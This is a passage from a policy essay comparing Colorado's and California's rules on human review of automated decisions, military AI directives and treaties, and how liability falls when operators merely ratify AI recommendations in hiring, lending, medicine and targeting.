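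Crenshaw asked the department to delete the condition that the outcome match the output, and that condition does not appear in the passages that Staney quotes from the adopted rules. If the department did delete it, the Chamber may regret the request, because the presumption now also covers decisions that went against the output, and employers have to raise the mismatch themselves.

The Chamber also objects that the rules on human review go beyond the statute, which Crenshaw summarizes as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override. The summary omits the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, which are both in the statute's definition.

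The complaint about timing is stronger. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned in September that businesses might have two months or less to prepare once the rules were settled. Businesses would need to train qualified reviewers, give them access to the primary evidence and build a system to document their work. The attorney general adopted the rules six weeks before the law takes effect. The department told businesses it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but as Crenshaw says, that statement doesn't bind anyone.

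Consumer advocates think the rules are too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) commented on the draft with two other groups, and its lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the provisions would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". Some of the law's terms support this worry. A company can refuse a human review that is not commercially reasonable, and it has 60 days to fix a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected candidate can't sue under it, and the firm will have to prove its case only if the attorney general's office asks. Contestability, in the comment on Colorado's rules mentioned earlier, adds that a candidate must be able to identify the grounds of a decision before she can challenge it.

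The law is not being enforced for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over its predecessor in April, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Staney reports that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge decides, and that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

### California's lighter test

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three conditions for human involvement: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it alongside other relevant information, and have the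 power to decide differently based on that review.

These conditions resemble what a Colorado employer must show in a rebuttal. The main difference is that Colorado's rules presume the output mattered once the decision-maker has seen it, while California's definition contains no such presumption.

| What the hiring manager did | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Hired the top-ranked candidate without looking at anything else | Covered | Covered |
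| Read the applications, held interviews, saw the scores and kept notes | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the firm can probably rebut this |
| Did the same but kept no notes | Probably not covered, if the regulator believes the firm | Covered in practice |

The third manager did the same work as the second. If the regulator investigates, a California firm still has to persuade it, but the firm has less reason to record anything in advance. California gives people more protection, though, if the firm's technology is covered. With some exceptions, they can opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it, and the firm has to explain the human's role before using the technology. The rules apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data.

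### Does anyone have to prove that a commander deliberated?

The strictest documentation rules apply to hiring and loans. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the American state laws don't cover them either.

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can readily understand.

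The directive does not define "appropriate", and US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. More importantly, it requires only that a weapon's design "allow" an officer to exercise judgement. She may never do so, and the directive does not require a record showing whether she did. It also applies to weapons, so software like Maven, which recommends targets for people to approve, largely falls outside it.

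The US launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It covers military AI broadly, including decision support. Its signatories agree to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also agree that the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit by their own defence staff. The declaration isn't legally binding. The material it opens to audit describes the system, so an auditor could have all of it and still not know how long anyone had looked at a target.

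Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the talks have not produced a binding treaty. The group's working text refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but it covers only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A weapon falls outside this definition if an officer has to approve each target, as the Israeli military says happens with Lavender's recommendations, even if the officer spends only 20 seconds on each approval.

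None of the three requires proof that a commander deliberated, but the existing laws of war come closer. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The US has not ratified the protocol, but its own *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, says that commanders must presume people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This resembles Colorado's presumption in form, since the person who wants to act needs evidence first, but no outside body can normally demand to see that evidence.

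Courts and investigators generally judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a displayed warning matters even if nobody read it. If CNN's sources are right about the strike in Minab, commanders could hardly argue that they could not have known the intelligence was old. But the test concerns whether the attack was reasonable. An officer who ratified a correct recommendation without checking it has probably broken her orders and may have neglected her duty to verify, but nobody was harmed unlawfully and an investigation is unlikely.

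### Liability when the operator only ratified

Ratification can change which law applies to an organisation. If a bank's clerks only ratify the AI's recommendations, the bank's decisions count as automated under Article 22 and may be unlawful even if they are accurate. A customer who seeks compensation under the GDPR for an unlawful decision has to show that it caused her damage. The bank is then liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

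In an ordinary negligence claim, the affected person generally also has to prove that a proper assessment would probably have changed the result. For the patient in the earlier example, whose operator almost certainly copied the recommendation, the chance that the operator's own judgement would have differed was about 19%. Courts usually require more than 50%, so she would lose if she relied on statistics alone, even though she could prove that nobody had assessed her claim. She would need specific evidence in her file, such as a test result that would have led any competent doctor to approve the claim.

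Ratifying may be the safer choice for the operator. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain haemorrhage. About half found him liable when the AI had missed it too, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had flagged it and he had disagreed. The study used short written scenarios, not trials, and none involved a radiologist approving a false alarm. Still, a doctor who knows of such attitudes has a reason to go along with the AI when she is unsure. A hospital that then disciplines her for approving a wrong recommendation puts her in a moral crumple zone, because she faces a risk whether she agrees or disagrees with the AI and has no control over either risk.

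The developer's share of liability depends on whether the product was defective. Under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. If a defective AI system and an operator's careless approval together cause harm, the approval does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, although the developer can seek a contribution from the operator's employer under national law.

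According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, developers and deployers in Colorado share liability for discrimination based on their relative fault, and contracts can't shift this liability from one to the other. If an employer's managers ratified every ranking, the developer will argue that they ignored its instructions for human review. The employer will reply that the developer sold the product as a way to avoid reading applications. The marketing material may then matter as much as the managers' logs, because developers are generally liable only for uses they intended or advertised.

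Criminal law is the hardest to apply. Most war crimes require intent, and an officer who approved a strike on a school because a system listed it as a factory did not intend to attack a school. Some international courts have accepted recklessness as enough, and approving hundreds of targets without reading them might be reckless, but the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires both intent and knowledge. The officer's commander, who set the pace and knew that nobody could check the targets, may seem more culpable. However, the doctrine of command responsibility punishes commanders for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. If the officer committed no crime because she didn't know what she was approving, there may be no crime for which her commander is responsible. The state must still make reparation for an unlawful attack by its forces, whether or not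 anyone decided to carry it out.
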